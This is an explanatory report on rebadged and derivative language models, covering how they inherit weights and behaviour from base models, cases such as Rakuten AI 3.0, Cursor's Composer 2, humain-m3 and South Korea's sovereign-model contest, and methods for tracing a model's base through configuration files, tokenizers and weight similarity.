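# Rebadged foundation models and who answers for their safety behavior

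## How one AI model is built on another, and what answering for it involves

Many developers of large language models start with the weights of an existing model (the trained numbers that determine its behavior), train them further on their own material and publish the result under a new name. The original is called the base model, and the new one is a derivative. The base often comes from another company in another country, and most developers say so. A derivative is a rebadged model if its developer renames it without clearly disclosing the base. Regulators, buyers, journalists and researchers who have to judge such a model need to know what it descends from, what it has kept from its base and which company answers for it.

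Rakuten AI 3.0 is a clear example of one model built on another. On 17 March 2026 the Japanese internet company Rakuten (2026) released it as "Japan's largest high-performance AI model". It came out of GENIAC, a program through which the economy ministry and the state agency NEDO promote AI development in Japan. On its product page, Rakuten credits "the best from the open-source community" along with its own bilingual data. Rakuten did not name the base model, as Coinlive reported, but users found the entry "deepseek_v3" in the configuration file, which tells software how to load the model. DeepSeek V3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, meaning that anyone may download its weights. Rakuten later added a notice acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright, according to the technology blog KOCPC. The last round of training was therefore Japanese but started from Chinese weights.

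### What passes from one model to the next

A language model is a long calculation. A tokenizer splits the text into pieces called tokens and gives each a number. The model turns these numbers into lists of values, multiplies them by large tables of weights, layer after layer, and ends with a probability for every token that could come next. The architecture specifies how many layers there are, how large the tables are and how they connect. Two developers can use the same architecture and end up with entirely different weights.

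Pretraining sets the numbers in the tables. The developer starts with random numbers, runs the model over an enormous body of text, and after each batch adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. This is the expensive stage. *中国模型，全球底座* (2026), 虎嗅网's article on the spread of Chinese open models, puts the cost of training a large model from scratch in the tens of millions of dollars.

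Fine-tuning continues training a model from its existing weights. If the base model has weights θ, the derivative has weights θ + Δ, where Δ is the change made by the new training. Whatever the new data doesn't affect stays roughly as the first developer left it. This is why fine-tuning takes little compute, and why the base matters to anyone judging the derivative.

The Arabic model humain-m3 illustrates how much of a model's ability can come from its base. HUMAIN, an AI company set up by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, released it in September 2026, three months after the Chinese company MiniMax released the base, MiniMax M3. Both have 428 billion weights. The further training used more than a trillion tokens of Arabic, according to the financial news site 华尔街见闻's *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特，中国开源模型拿下“国家级大客户* (2026). By HUMAIN's own figures, this training raised the average score on seven Arabic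 benchmarks by 9 percentage points, from about 80 percent to 89.4 percent.

A merge combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic, with no training at all. A user of Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, made one out of Rakuten's model. TylorShine, in *RAI-3.0-R1-VECTOR*, gives the formula:

new weights = DeepSeek-R1-0528 + (RakutenAI-3.0 − DeepSeek-V3-0324)

Subtracting each weight in DeepSeek V3 from the corresponding weight in Rakuten's model leaves Δ, the effect of Rakuten's Japanese training. Adding Δ to the weights of R1, DeepSeek's model for step-by-step reasoning, produces a merged model that inherits something from all three. This works only if the three models have weight tables of the same shape and, in practice, a common ancestor. Without a common ancestor, the weight in a given position would do a different job in each model.

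Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, which passes on behavior without copying weights. The developer collects a teacher model's answers, or its probabilities for every possible next token, and trains a student model to reproduce them. The student can have a different architecture and start from random weights, but it may still pick up the knowledge, style and errors that appear in the teacher's outputs.

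A shared tokenizer gives a model only a vocabulary and the numbering of its tokens. A developer can pretrain a new model with a borrowed tokenizer, or replace a derivative's tokenizer while keeping most of the base model's weights. A matching tokenizer is therefore a reason to investigate further, but not proof that one model was built on the other.

### Four claims about where a model comes from

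Statements about a model's origin mostly come down to one of four claims, and announcements tend to blur them.

"Trained from scratch" means that the developer did the pretraining, starting from random weights. HUMAIN said this of an earlier model, ALLaM 34B. According to 虎嗅网, a team of more than 120 specialists trained that model inside Saudi Arabia. The claim covers only the weights, so it would still be true if the developer pretrained the model on text generated by someone else's model.

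A developer may instead claim to have trained new weights for the same architecture. Cisco, the network equipment company, gives the example of Meta's Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA, which share an architecture and a tokenizer although separate teams trained them from scratch. The "deepseek_v3" entry in Rakuten's file therefore did not by itself prove that Rakuten had used DeepSeek's weights, because a company that trained its own weights for DeepSeek's published architecture might have had the same entry. The later copyright notice is better evidence, because a company that had borrowed only the architecture would have had much less reason to add one.

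The claim that a model is a fine-tune of a named base is the most informative of the four, though that base may itself be built on another model. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Cisco and the startup VAIL, gives an example from the Nemotron models of the American chipmaker Nvidia. The documentation for AceReason-Nemotron-7B names DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as its parent. DeepSeek made that parent by training a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba on the outputs of R1. A model released under an American company's name therefore has weights from Alibaba and behavior from DeepSeek, and this lineage is openly documented.

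Finally, a developer may say, or a rival may allege, that a model was trained on another model's outputs. Governments now trade this accusation. In July 2026, China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). This kind of claim is the hardest of the four to check because there are no copied weights to find. It can also be true alongside any of the other three. Nvidia documents its use of Qwen models to produce training data, so, as Chang and colleagues point out, even a Nemotron model with Nvidia's own base weights may have learned from Qwen's text.

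### Six kinds of supply-chain information

A label such as "Japanese model" or "Chinese model" conflates several facts. Chang and colleagues distinguish six kinds of information about a model's supply chain, and match the policy questions to the evidence that could answer them. The table combines the two.

| Kind of information | What it covers | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational attribution | Who develops, releases, licenses or distributes the model | Jurisdiction, sanctions, procurement preferences |
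| Model-weight provenance | The chain of base models, fine-tunes, formal distillation, merges and pruning behind the weights | Inherited flaws and behavior |
| Data provenance | The sources of the training and evaluation data, and what developers did to them | Inherited flaws and behavior |
| Model-mediated training influence | Other models that supplied synthetic text, labels, critiques, reasoning traces or reward signals | Inherited behavior where no weights passed |
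| Operational control | Who hosts the running system, updates it or keeps technical authority over it | Data leaks, remote access, interruption of service |
| Behavioral characteristics | Similarities that an outsider can observe | Evidence about lineage, short of proof |

Much of the public worry about foreign models concerns operational control, while much of the public argument is about weights. Either can be foreign without the other. For example, a bank that runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers may send nothing to the Chinese developer and receive no updates from it. A service with a domestic name and domestic weights may run on a foreign company's cloud.

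Cisco and VAIL define model provenance narrowly, as "the verifiable derivation history of a model's trained weights". Two models share provenance only if a causal chain connects them. Under Cisco's Model Provenance Constitution, which sets out the definition, that chain can consist of further training from trained weights, distillation, a mechanical change (such as pruning, merging or storing the weights at lower precision), an exact copy, or any sequence of these. A shared architecture, tokenizer, training data, benchmark scores or family name does not count. For example, the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models are unrelated under this definition because Meta trained each from its own random starting weights.

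Cisco defines related models so narrowly because a false positive, a test result that calls two unrelated models related, can lead to a licensing accusation or a security alert against a developer who copied nothing. In doubtful cases the Constitution therefore treats two models as independent and relies on manual review, licence audits and forensic work to catch the related models this misses. That rule is sensible for a company sorting thousands of models, but it suits a regulator less well when a developer has hidden the base model on purpose, because the developer then gets the benefit of the doubt after destroying the evidence.

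The treatment of distillation is also awkward. Formal distillation creates a provenance link, even though no weights pass from teacher to student, but training on synthetic data alone does not. In both cases one model's outputs shape another model's weights, and the boundary between the two methods is not obvious. Cisco itself counts synthetic data among the unsettled areas. The narrow sense of provenance suits licence questions and tracing inherited weights, but explaining why a model answers as it does also requires the fourth row of the table.

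### How common derivatives are

South Korea has the best recent count. In October 2026 the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea published a study by Choi Seong-jin, a business professor at Hanyang University, of 1,845 derivatives that Korea-linked accounts put on Hugging Face between January and August. Moon (2026) reports in *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models* that 49.3 percent had Chinese bases, 35.9 percent American and 14.9 percent Korean. The Chinese share rose from 1.2 percent in 2023 to 22 percent in 2025. The American share was 79.5 percent in 2023.

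Nearly all of the Chinese share comes from one family, Qwen. It was the base of 864 derivatives, or 46.8 percent of the total, while DeepSeek, which is much better known in Korea, was the base of 19, according to 이 (2026), in *국내 AI 파생 모델 절반이 중국산…알리바바 '큐원'에 편중*. The study attributes Qwen's lead to its range of sizes, its 119 languages and its tools for developers. Qwen is also common outside Korea, and was the base of 39 percent of all fine-tuned models that developers created on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025, according to the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*.

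Headlines overstated what the Korean figure shows. Choi counted only derivatives, which excludes models that Korean companies pretrained themselves, so "half of Korea's new models" should read "half of the new derivatives". The count also gives a weekend experiment the same weight as a product with a million users. Reported commercial use looks different. 李 and 唐 (2026) report in *韩智库报告：今年1至8月，韩国近半新AI模型基于中国基模* that none of the 102 companies in the study's survey said they used Chinese AI, while 14 of 57 individual developers had code repositories involving Chinese models. A robotics researcher they interviewed sees no contradiction, since uploads reflect what developers try out and surveys reflect what companies formally buy. That may well be right, but some companies may also not know what their suppliers' models are derived from, and an official whom Moon quotes did say that their services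 with heavy traffic run mainly on models such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

Researchers who sort Hugging Face models by base usually rely on the uploader, who can name the base in a field on the model's page. The 1,845 derivatives are therefore mostly disclosed ones. A rebadged model would be missing from such a count or be listed under the wrong base. Cisco warns that uploaders can fake this documentation or strip details from it. No comparable count of undisclosed derivatives exists, and what the public knows about them comes from individual cases.

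### Four questions about who answers

"Who is responsible for this model?" is really four questions, and they can have four different answers.

One question is who owes attribution, the notice or credit that a licence requires for the base model. This is between the developer of the derivative and the developer of the base. KOCPC reports that Rakuten's first upload replaced DeepSeek's licence text with Rakuten's own licence. Licences can also restrict who may use a model. 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] 중국 AI에 내준 안방…한국 이용 제한 현실로* found that some of the licences Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax attach to their open-weight models leave South Korea out of the permitted territory. A Korean buyer who does not know the base model cannot tell whether such a clause applies.

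Answering for a model also raises the question of who must test and document it. A safety evaluation tests whether one version of a model can or will do harmful things under stated settings. The base developer's results describe θ, so they may not hold for θ + Δ, the version the public gets. Someone has to decide which results still hold and rerun the other tests. EU law assigns much of this work to the provider, the party that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The words "or has it developed" matter for a case like humain-m3, which HUMAIN (2026) says it commissioned and MiniMax delivered.

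Who pays for harm depends on what went wrong and whether the fault lies in the base model, the fine-tuning, or the way a company used the model. Often the injured person has dealt only with the company that used the model and has never heard of the ones that built or fine-tuned it.

Another question is who must tell the public where the model comes from. Buyers, taxpayers and users have an interest in knowing, but a licence gives them no rights. HUMAIN's press release named MiniMax as the developer in its headline, but only after the first announcement had described a "100% Saudi Model", according to 虎嗅网. Where a state pays for independence from foreign technology, a model's origin can decide who gets the money. South Korea dropped Naver Cloud from its sovereign AI program in 2026 over components taken from Qwen. A licence may require only a credit in a file among the weights, which hardly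 any of the model's users will ever open.

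## Models whose foreign base was found out after release

Most of the known cases of rebadging came to light because someone opened the model's files and read a label that the developer had left behind. Such discoveries began before the recent cases involving Chinese base models. In November 2023 users noticed that Yi-34B, from the Chinese startup 01.AI, had the architecture of Meta's Llama with two components renamed. 01.AI promised to restore the names but maintained that it had trained the weights itself. In June 2024 a team that included Stanford students withdrew Llama3-V, a model that reads images, after the Chinese developers of MiniCPM-V showed that it could even read ancient bamboo strips, an ability they had given their own model by training it on unpublished data.

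### Rakuten AI 3.0

Rakuten announced its model in December 2025, three months before outsiders could inspect it. Rakuten (2025) reported top scores on Japanese benchmarks and said the model could cut the cost of powering the company's own services by up to 90 percent. At that point the model ran inside those services. On 17 March 2026 the company released the weights on Hugging Face under the Apache 2.0 licence, along with a configuration file that contained the entry "deepseek_v3".

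The model's dimensions pointed to the same base. It is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the model's weights to process each token. The model card, Rakuten's documentation for users, lists 671 billion parameters (weights) in total, 37 billion of them active for any one token, and a context of 128,000 tokens. Coinlive noted that the parameter scale and context match those of DeepSeek V3. Pretraining new weights to exactly those dimensions would have meant paying to produce a model like one DeepSeek already releases for free.

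DeepSeek's MIT licence requires little more than keeping its notice with any copy. KOCPC reports that critics called Rakuten's removal of the notice "license laundering". Rakuten acknowledged DeepSeek's copyright only after the backlash, in a file named NOTICE. KOCPC, a blog openly hostile to Rakuten, repeats the verdict that this fix was late and insincere. The order of events can be checked without relying on the blog, because Hugging Face keeps a dated history of changes to a model's files.

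Rakuten's headline claim, "Japan's largest high-performance AI model," was not strictly false. It described the model's size and quality, not who had pretrained it. Many readers assumed Rakuten had, partly because the economy ministry's GENIAC program had supported the work, with computing power according to Coinlive. GENIAC doesn't seem to have required a Japanese base. Another participant, the Tokyo company ABEJA, used the program to continue training Mistral's Mixtral and later Alibaba's Qwen, and included the base's name in each model's name. Rakuten could probably have done the same and kept GENIAC's support.

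### Composer 2 and the coding models before it

Cursor, an American company that makes an AI code editor, does not publish its models' weights, so outsiders had no configuration file to read when it launched the coding model Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. A developer inspecting the traffic between the editor and its servers instead found the model's internal identifier, "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from Moonshot AI in Beijing, the "p" stands for a decimal point, and "rl" is the usual abbreviation for reinforcement learning. The identifier suggests that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, since few engineers would name their own company's model after another company's. It is not proof, because engineers do sometimes leave old names in place.

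Cursor confirmed the base quickly. Its vice president of developer education, Lee Robinson, said the base accounted for about a quarter of the total compute, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. That would mean Cursor used roughly three times as much compute on its own training as Moonshot had used on Kimi K2.5. But compute is a poor measure of how much of the model's ability or behavior comes from Cursor. Reinforcement learning uses a great deal of compute for each change to the weights, because the model makes many long attempts at a task and learns from the results. Most of what a model knows, including what it knows about programming languages, comes from pretraining.

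Moonshot employees accused Cursor of a licence violation and then deleted their posts, as *Cursor's Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained* recounts. But on 20 March Moonshot's official account congratulated Cursor and said Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership", in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. VibecodedThis' *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5* offers two explanations for the reversal. Moonshot's pretraining team may not have known about a deal that Fireworks had arranged, or the controversy may have forced the parties to make a deal. There is little evidence for either explanation beyond the timing.

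The dispute mattered because Kimi's licence asks commercial users above a certain size to display the model's name. *Cursor’s Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained* puts Cursor's reported revenue at about $167 million a month, far over the threshold. Moonshot's statement may have settled that question between the two companies. But Cursor's customers were not party to the arrangement, and the launch post they had read did not mention Kimi. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger conceded that it was "a miss to not mention the Kimi base".

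After the discovery, Cursor still built its next version, Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes Composer 2.5 as a rival to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at a fraction of the price.

Two American coding models had raised the same suspicion in late 2025. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, said it had produced SWE-1.5 by reinforcement learning on a leading open-source base, which it did not name. Users who questioned the model came to believe the base was GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Zhipu. Cursor did not name a base for its first Composer either. According to VibecodedThis, users became suspicious of that model too, and some pointed to its tokenizer and to Chinese text in its reasoning. This is weaker evidence than an internal identifier. A developer can reuse a tokenizer without the weights, and a model trained on web text may switch into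 Chinese or give another model's name as its own, whatever its base. Cognition's case is also milder than Cursor's, because Cognition disclosed in its announcement that it had built on an existing model.

### humain-m3

HUMAIN had not released the weights of its Saudi model, so there were no files or identifier to check, and researchers recognized the base from the model's advertised size. 凤凰网's *惊天大瓜！中东土豪发纯血大模型，背后底座竟是MiniMax？* (2026) describes a post on X that promoted a national model as 100 percent Saudi in origin and claimed that it surpassed the world's strongest models, ran on servers in the kingdom and would soon have open weights. That same night, researchers noticed that the model, a mixture of experts, exactly matched MiniMax M3 in size, with 428 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. The poster then acknowledged that the core of the model came from MiniMax.

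Chinese coverage disagrees about who made the "100% Saudi" claim, which matters for judging HUMAIN. 虎嗅网 treats the claim as the first announcement of the model, while 凤凰网 attributes it to a Saudi internet user, although one who wrote "we". In its formal announcement of 3 September, carried by the Bahraini news site GDN Online, HUMAIN placed the model in the MiniMax-M3 lineage. Under a strict definition, then, humain-m3 was a rebadged model for a matter of hours, and perhaps only on social media.

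凤凰网 reports that Saudi engineers took a Chinese base and trained it on a trillion Arabic tokens. But in the announcement, HUMAIN credits MiniMax with developing the model, which HUMAIN had commissioned. This suggests that MiniMax also did at least part of the Arabic training. Rakuten and Cursor each took a published model and trained it themselves, whereas HUMAIN seems to have ordered a model from the company that made the base, to release under its own name.

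None of this hurt MiniMax's shares, which rose by as much as 11.3 percent on 4 September before closing 1.8 percent up, according to Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3* (2026). Yicai called humain-m3 the world's first large language model designed specifically for Arabic, which can't be right, since HUMAIN already had its own ALLaM family. Al-Monitor, in *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026), took the launch as a sign that the kingdom was deepening its AI ties with China while pursuing partnerships with American technology companies.

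HUMAIN opened humain-m3 to researchers and developers as a preview while safety training was still under way, a detail of the announcement that got much less attention than the model's country of origin. The company aimed to publish the weights in October, under MiniMax's licence, once that training was complete. Anyone who tested the preview in September therefore tested a different version from the one HUMAIN meant to release.

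### A base named from the start

When a public body names a foreign base itself, there is little drama, as Singapore shows. AI Singapore, a national research program, develops the SEA-LION models for the languages of Southeast Asia. In November 2025 it released Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT, a version of SEA-LION v4 that it made by training Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on more than 100 billion further tokens of regional text. It announced the model together with Alibaba's cloud division. People then argued about whether a state program should turn from American bases to a Chinese one. They could debate that policy question from the day of release because AI Singapore had disclosed the base.

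The name Qwen-SEA-LION also lets buyers identify the model's base. AI Singapore had already published a version of SEA-LION v4 based on Google's Gemma, so a ministry or company that is not allowed to use Chinese weights can choose that version without hiring anyone to examine the files. Rakuten AI 3.0 is technically the same kind of product as Qwen-SEA-LION, a large Chinese model with further training in local languages, but its name does not identify its base.

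### South Korea's independence rule

South Korea set a rule about models' origin in a competition, and then had to decide what the rule meant. The science ministry's project to develop a national foundation model, known as Dokpamo, has received about 200 billion won ($151 million) in state support, according to Moon. It began with five teams and is to end with two. Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* reports that the ministry's guidance asked for a domestic model whose developer carries out everything from design to pretraining, and excluded derivatives made by fine-tuning an overseas model.

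Naver Cloud, part of the company that runs Korea's largest search engine, was one of the five. On 29 December 2025 it released HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, which adds vision, voice and the use of software tools to an earlier reasoning model (Naver, 2025). To handle images, a language model needs an encoder, a separate network that turns each image into lists of numbers of the kind the model already processes. In early January critics compared the weights of Naver's vision encoder with those of the encoder in Alibaba's Qwen and found a cosine similarity of 99.51 percent, according to *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026). Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Encoders trained separately from random weights would normally have a similarity close to zero.

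Naver didn't contest the finding. It said it had "strategically adopted a proven external encoder" for compatibility and efficiency, according to The Asia Business Daily, and denied that this showed a lack of technological independence. A day later, a representative told the same newspaper that the encoder was a kind of tool that Naver could replace with its own.

The ministry announced the first-round results on 15 January 2026. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert assessment for 35 and user feedback for 25. On points alone, only NC AI would have been eliminated, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026). Naver had enough points but was eliminated for failing on independence.

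Second vice minister Ryu Je-myeong gave the reasons in a briefing that Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026) transcribes. Ryu said that external encoders are common in development, but that Naver had used this one frozen, with Alibaba's weights unchanged. The Asia Business Daily quotes a stricter version of the rule, under which a team may use open-source material only if it resets the weights and retrains them on its own data. A team that fine-tunes Qwen's encoder would satisfy Ryu's version, because the encoder is no longer frozen, but would fail the stricter one, because most of what the encoder can do still comes from Alibaba's training. Ryu seems to have seen this gap, and promised that later rounds would score teams by how much of the training they had done themselves.

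Naver argued that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed one played a small part in the model. The ministry disregarded this argument because it arrived after the evaluation had begun. Ryu also said that Naver had not asked about encoders beforehand. But by Ryu's account, Naver had disclosed its use of outside weights in its technical report, and the ministry cleared the other teams after verifying their reports. When a check relies on documents written by the contestants, a team that doesn't mention what it borrowed is more likely to pass than one that does, unless someone outside compares the weights.

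Academics disagreed about whether the rule was right. Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University found the decision predictable because the state wants these models for core national infrastructure, so they must not carry a risk of technological dependence. Kyung-jeon Lee of Kyung Hee University thought the test should be whether the developer has the rights and the control to modify the model and run it independently, rather than whether the model was trained from scratch.

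The argument from control is hard to rebut for the borrowed encoder, because Naver had the weights on its own machines and Alibaba could neither switch them off nor change them. But the ministry was also funding teams to gain experience. Ryu said that they should do the training themselves "rather than free-riding on someone else's training experience", and controlling a finished encoder doesn't teach a team how to make the next one. Whether Naver deserved to be eliminated therefore depends on whether the state was funding control of a model or the ability to train one. The ministry's guidance suggested the ability to train, but it was unclear enough that Naver could have misjudged how far the requirement applied to a model's components.

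Naver lost its place in the contest but little else. It told Digital Today that it respected the judgment and was not considering a second bid, although the ministry had opened the vacant place to eliminated teams. In June 2026 Naver's AI brand, CLOVA (2026), described how it trains its own vision encoders and tests them on Korean objects, places and printed text. In September a consortium led by Naver Cloud beat one led by SK Telecom for a separate state project to develop a sovereign cybersecurity model. The project comes with up to 256 Nvidia processors from the government (The Korea Times, *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity*, 2026).

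The startup Motif Technologies took the vacant place in the main contest. In the second-round results, which the ministry announced on 18 August, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced again. Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that Motif was eliminated despite its strong results on global benchmarks. Motif had scored highest of the four on the main international benchmark, with 11.9 points out of 25 against an average of 9.48.

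This time the ministry raised the points for independence and practical usefulness from 10 to 15, and ten outside experts also checked each model against a minimum standard of independence, according to 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*. In January the ministry planned to choose the last two teams by the end of 2026. It now expects to choose them early in 2027, according to 박 (2026), in *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*.

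### Borrowed code and borrowed methods

SK Telecom faced a different complaint in the first round. Critics said that the inference code of its model, A.X K1, resembled DeepSeek's. Inference code loads and runs a model's weights, which are stored in separate files, and a developer may well adapt published code so that common software can run a new model. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (Cheon, Park and colleagues, 2026) states that SK Telecom trained the model from scratch on about 10 trillion tokens. It gives the model's size as 519 billion parameters; DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion.

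The ministry took much the same view. Evaluators had criticized both SK Telecom and Upstage for failing to reference open-source work properly, and Upstage had also faced an accusation about its weights. Ryu said the experts broadly saw the poor referencing as an ethical shortcoming, not a technical defect that would decide whether a team passed. That seems right for the code. The complaint about A.X K1 looks like the one against Rakuten, since both began with DeepSeek's mark on a supporting file. But Rakuten's model also matched DeepSeek's dimensions, and the company later acknowledged DeepSeek's copyright. A.X K1 has different dimensions, and its developers claim they did the pretraining.

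The accusation against Sarvam AI is weaker still. Sarvam, a Bengaluru startup backed by the Indian government's AI program, presented models of 30 and 105 billion parameters in February 2026 and said it had trained both from scratch. Some commentators pointed out that the larger model uses multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's technique for compressing what a model keeps in memory about earlier text, and concluded that Sarvam had started from a DeepSeek model.

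Using DeepSeek's technique doesn't show that Sarvam built its model from DeepSeek's weights. DeepSeek described the technique in a public paper so that others could use it, and any competent team can build it into a model trained from scratch. DeepSeek's large models with this design also have 236 billion and 671 billion parameters, so their weights would not fit a model of 105 billion without drastic cutting. To prove the accusation, a critic would need to find DeepSeek's weights, or a recognizable remnant of them, in Sarvam's files. Sarvam's record also counts a little in its favor, because when it built Sarvam-M on a foreign model in May 2025, it named Mistral Small as the base and put up with the criticism that followed.

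### The cases compared

Rakuten and Cursor could each have taken a few minutes to remove the label that revealed the base model. The known cases therefore mostly involve developers who were careless or in a hurry, and they are weak evidence of how often careful developers have hidden a base successfully. The penalties were light. Only Naver lost a place in a publicly funded program, and only because that program had made origin a condition in advance.

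| Model | Claim at release | Trace | Developer's answer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakuten AI 3.0 | Japan's largest high-performance model | "deepseek_v3" in the configuration file; identical dimensions | Added a notice of DeepSeek's copyright | Public criticism |
| Composer 2 | Cursor's own coding model | Internal identifier naming Kimi K2.5 | Confirmed the base and called the omission a miss | Moonshot declared the use authorized; Composer 2.5 kept the base |
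| SWE-1.5 | Reinforcement learning on an unnamed open base | The model's answers to users | Had disclosed that a base existed, but not which | Suspicion of GLM-4.6 |
| First Composer | Cursor's own coding model | Tokenizer; Chinese in its reasoning | Named no base at launch | Suspicion only |
| humain-m3 | "100% Saudi", in a post on X | Same total and active parameters as MiniMax M3 | Poster conceded; HUMAIN's release named MiniMax | MiniMax's shares rose |
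| HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think | Entry in a contest for independent models | Encoder weights 99.51 percent similar to Qwen's | Admitted it and defended the choice | Elimination; later won another state project |
| A.X K1 | Trained from scratch | Inference code resembling DeepSeek's | Claims its own pretraining | Criticism for poor referencing; still in the contest |
| Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 | Further training of Qwen | None needed; the base is in the name | Disclosed from the start | Debate about policy |
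| Sarvam 105B | Trained from scratch | A published DeepSeek technique | Claims its own pretraining | Accusation unproven |

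## Finding the base when the weights can be downloaded

A model's weights are much harder to disguise than a label such as "deepseek_v3", which a developer can delete in a minute. Anyone who can download both the suspect model and its possible base can compare, in order, their configuration files, tokenizers, weights, and internal activations (the values a model computes as it processes text). Configuration files and tokenizers produce a short list of candidates, and comparing weights can come close to proving which one is the base. Activations help when the developer has changed the weights too much to compare directly.

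### Configuration files and tokenizers

The configuration file lists the model's dimensions: the number of layers, the width (how many values pass from one layer to the next), the number of experts and the vocabulary size. The investigator looks for published models with the same combination. The dimensions are more reliable than any name in the file, because a developer can change the name freely, while the weight tables won't load unless the dimensions are right.

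Two models can have identical dimensions without sharing a base, as Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA do. Models with different dimensions may still share one, because a developer can cut layers from a base model, duplicate some of them, or copy one block several times to make the experts of a larger model.

The investigator compares the tokenizers' lists of tokens, the number assigned to each token, and the special markers. Two developers who built tokenizers separately would not number 100,000 tokens the same way. If the suspect has a candidate's entire vocabulary in the same order, followed by a few thousand Japanese or Arabic additions, its developer almost certainly extended the candidate's tokenizer, though the model's weights may still be the developer's own.

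Matching on these features can also lead to the wrong member of the right family. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) looked for the bases of five models that DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into smaller models. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version, tokenizer family and size pointed to the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, but the documented base is Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That error matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the base is Chinese, but it matters more to someone who plans to rely on the base model's safety tests.

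### Comparing weights with cosine similarity

Most weight comparisons use cosine similarity. The investigator writes out a weight table from each model as a long list of numbers, a and b, and computes

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where ‖a‖, the length of a, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other, −1 if it is a negative multiple, and 0 if the two are perpendicular.

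Two long lists of unrelated numbers usually score very close to 0. If each list has n independent random numbers that average zero, the scores have a standard deviation of about 1/√n. When n is 4,096, a common width for a language model, that is 1/64, or about 0.016, so a score of 0.1 would be more than six standard deviations from zero. For a full table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, which has nearly 17 million entries, the standard deviation falls to about 0.0002.

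A fine-tuned model's weights usually have a cosine similarity close to 1 with its base's weights. If the fine-tuning change Δ is a tenth as long as the original weights θ and perpendicular to them, the similarity is 1/√1.01, or about 0.995. Two models that started from different random weights normally have a similarity near 0 on their large weight matrices, even if they share an architecture.

If two models share a tokenizer, the embedding table, which holds one row of weights for each token, is a good place to look for evidence of a shared base. Training changes a token's row mainly when that token appears in the text. A company that fine-tunes a Chinese model on Japanese will barely change the rows for rare tokens from other languages, so those rows should still nearly match the base.

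### Normalization weights and the accusation against Upstage

Some weights have high similarity scores between any two models. A language model has normalization steps between its large tables, which rescale the list of values and multiply each one by its own weight. Developers usually set these weights to 1 before training, so in many models they stay positive and fairly close together.

Suppose the normalization weights of two unrelated models average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The product of two corresponding entries then averages 1 × 1 = 1, while the square of an entry averages 1² + 0.1² = 1.01. The cosine similarity is therefore about 1/1.01, or 0.99. This similarity comes entirely from the shared average, so if the investigator first subtracts the average from every entry, only the unrelated deviations remain and the score drops to about 0.

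This was the flaw in an accusation against Upstage, one of the companies in South Korea's contest for an independent national model. On 1 January 2026, the chief executive of another Korean startup, Sionic AI, published an analysis claiming that Upstage's Solar Open 100B came from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu. The main evidence was a cosine similarity of about 0.99 between the two models' normalization weights, which is what the calculation above gives for unrelated models. These weights are also a tiny part of Solar Open. It has 48 layers, two normalization steps in each and a width of 4,096, which makes about 400,000 normalization weights out of roughly 100 billion in total.

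Upstage answered at a public session in Seoul the next day. It argued that independently trained models also score high on these weights, and it showed logs and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from its own training run. The accuser then apologized. The training records mattered more than the argument about the test, because a flaw in the test does not settle where the model came from. A company that had started from GLM's weights would have no checkpoints from when its model was still close to random.

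The complaint about code was better founded. Upstage had reused open-source inference code written for GLM without crediting it properly, and the contest's evaluators criticized it for this.

### Rio 3.5 and the arithmetic of a merge

A merge has two parents or more, and a direct comparison can easily miss one of them. In the simplest kind, every weight in the merged model M is a weighted sum of the corresponding weights in its parents A and B:

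M = αA + (1 − α)B

Subtracting B from both sides gives

M − B = α(A − B)

The difference between the merge and one parent is therefore a fixed fraction of the difference between the parents. An investigator can check this table by table. The cosine similarity between M − B and A − B should be close to 1, and the fraction α should be about the same in every table.

The subtraction is essential if A is itself a fine-tune of B, because then all three models score close to 1 against one another, and someone who compared only M with B would conclude that B was the base. The differences are much more informative. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study of model families, found that the changes made by separate fine-tunes of the same model usually point in nearly unrelated directions.

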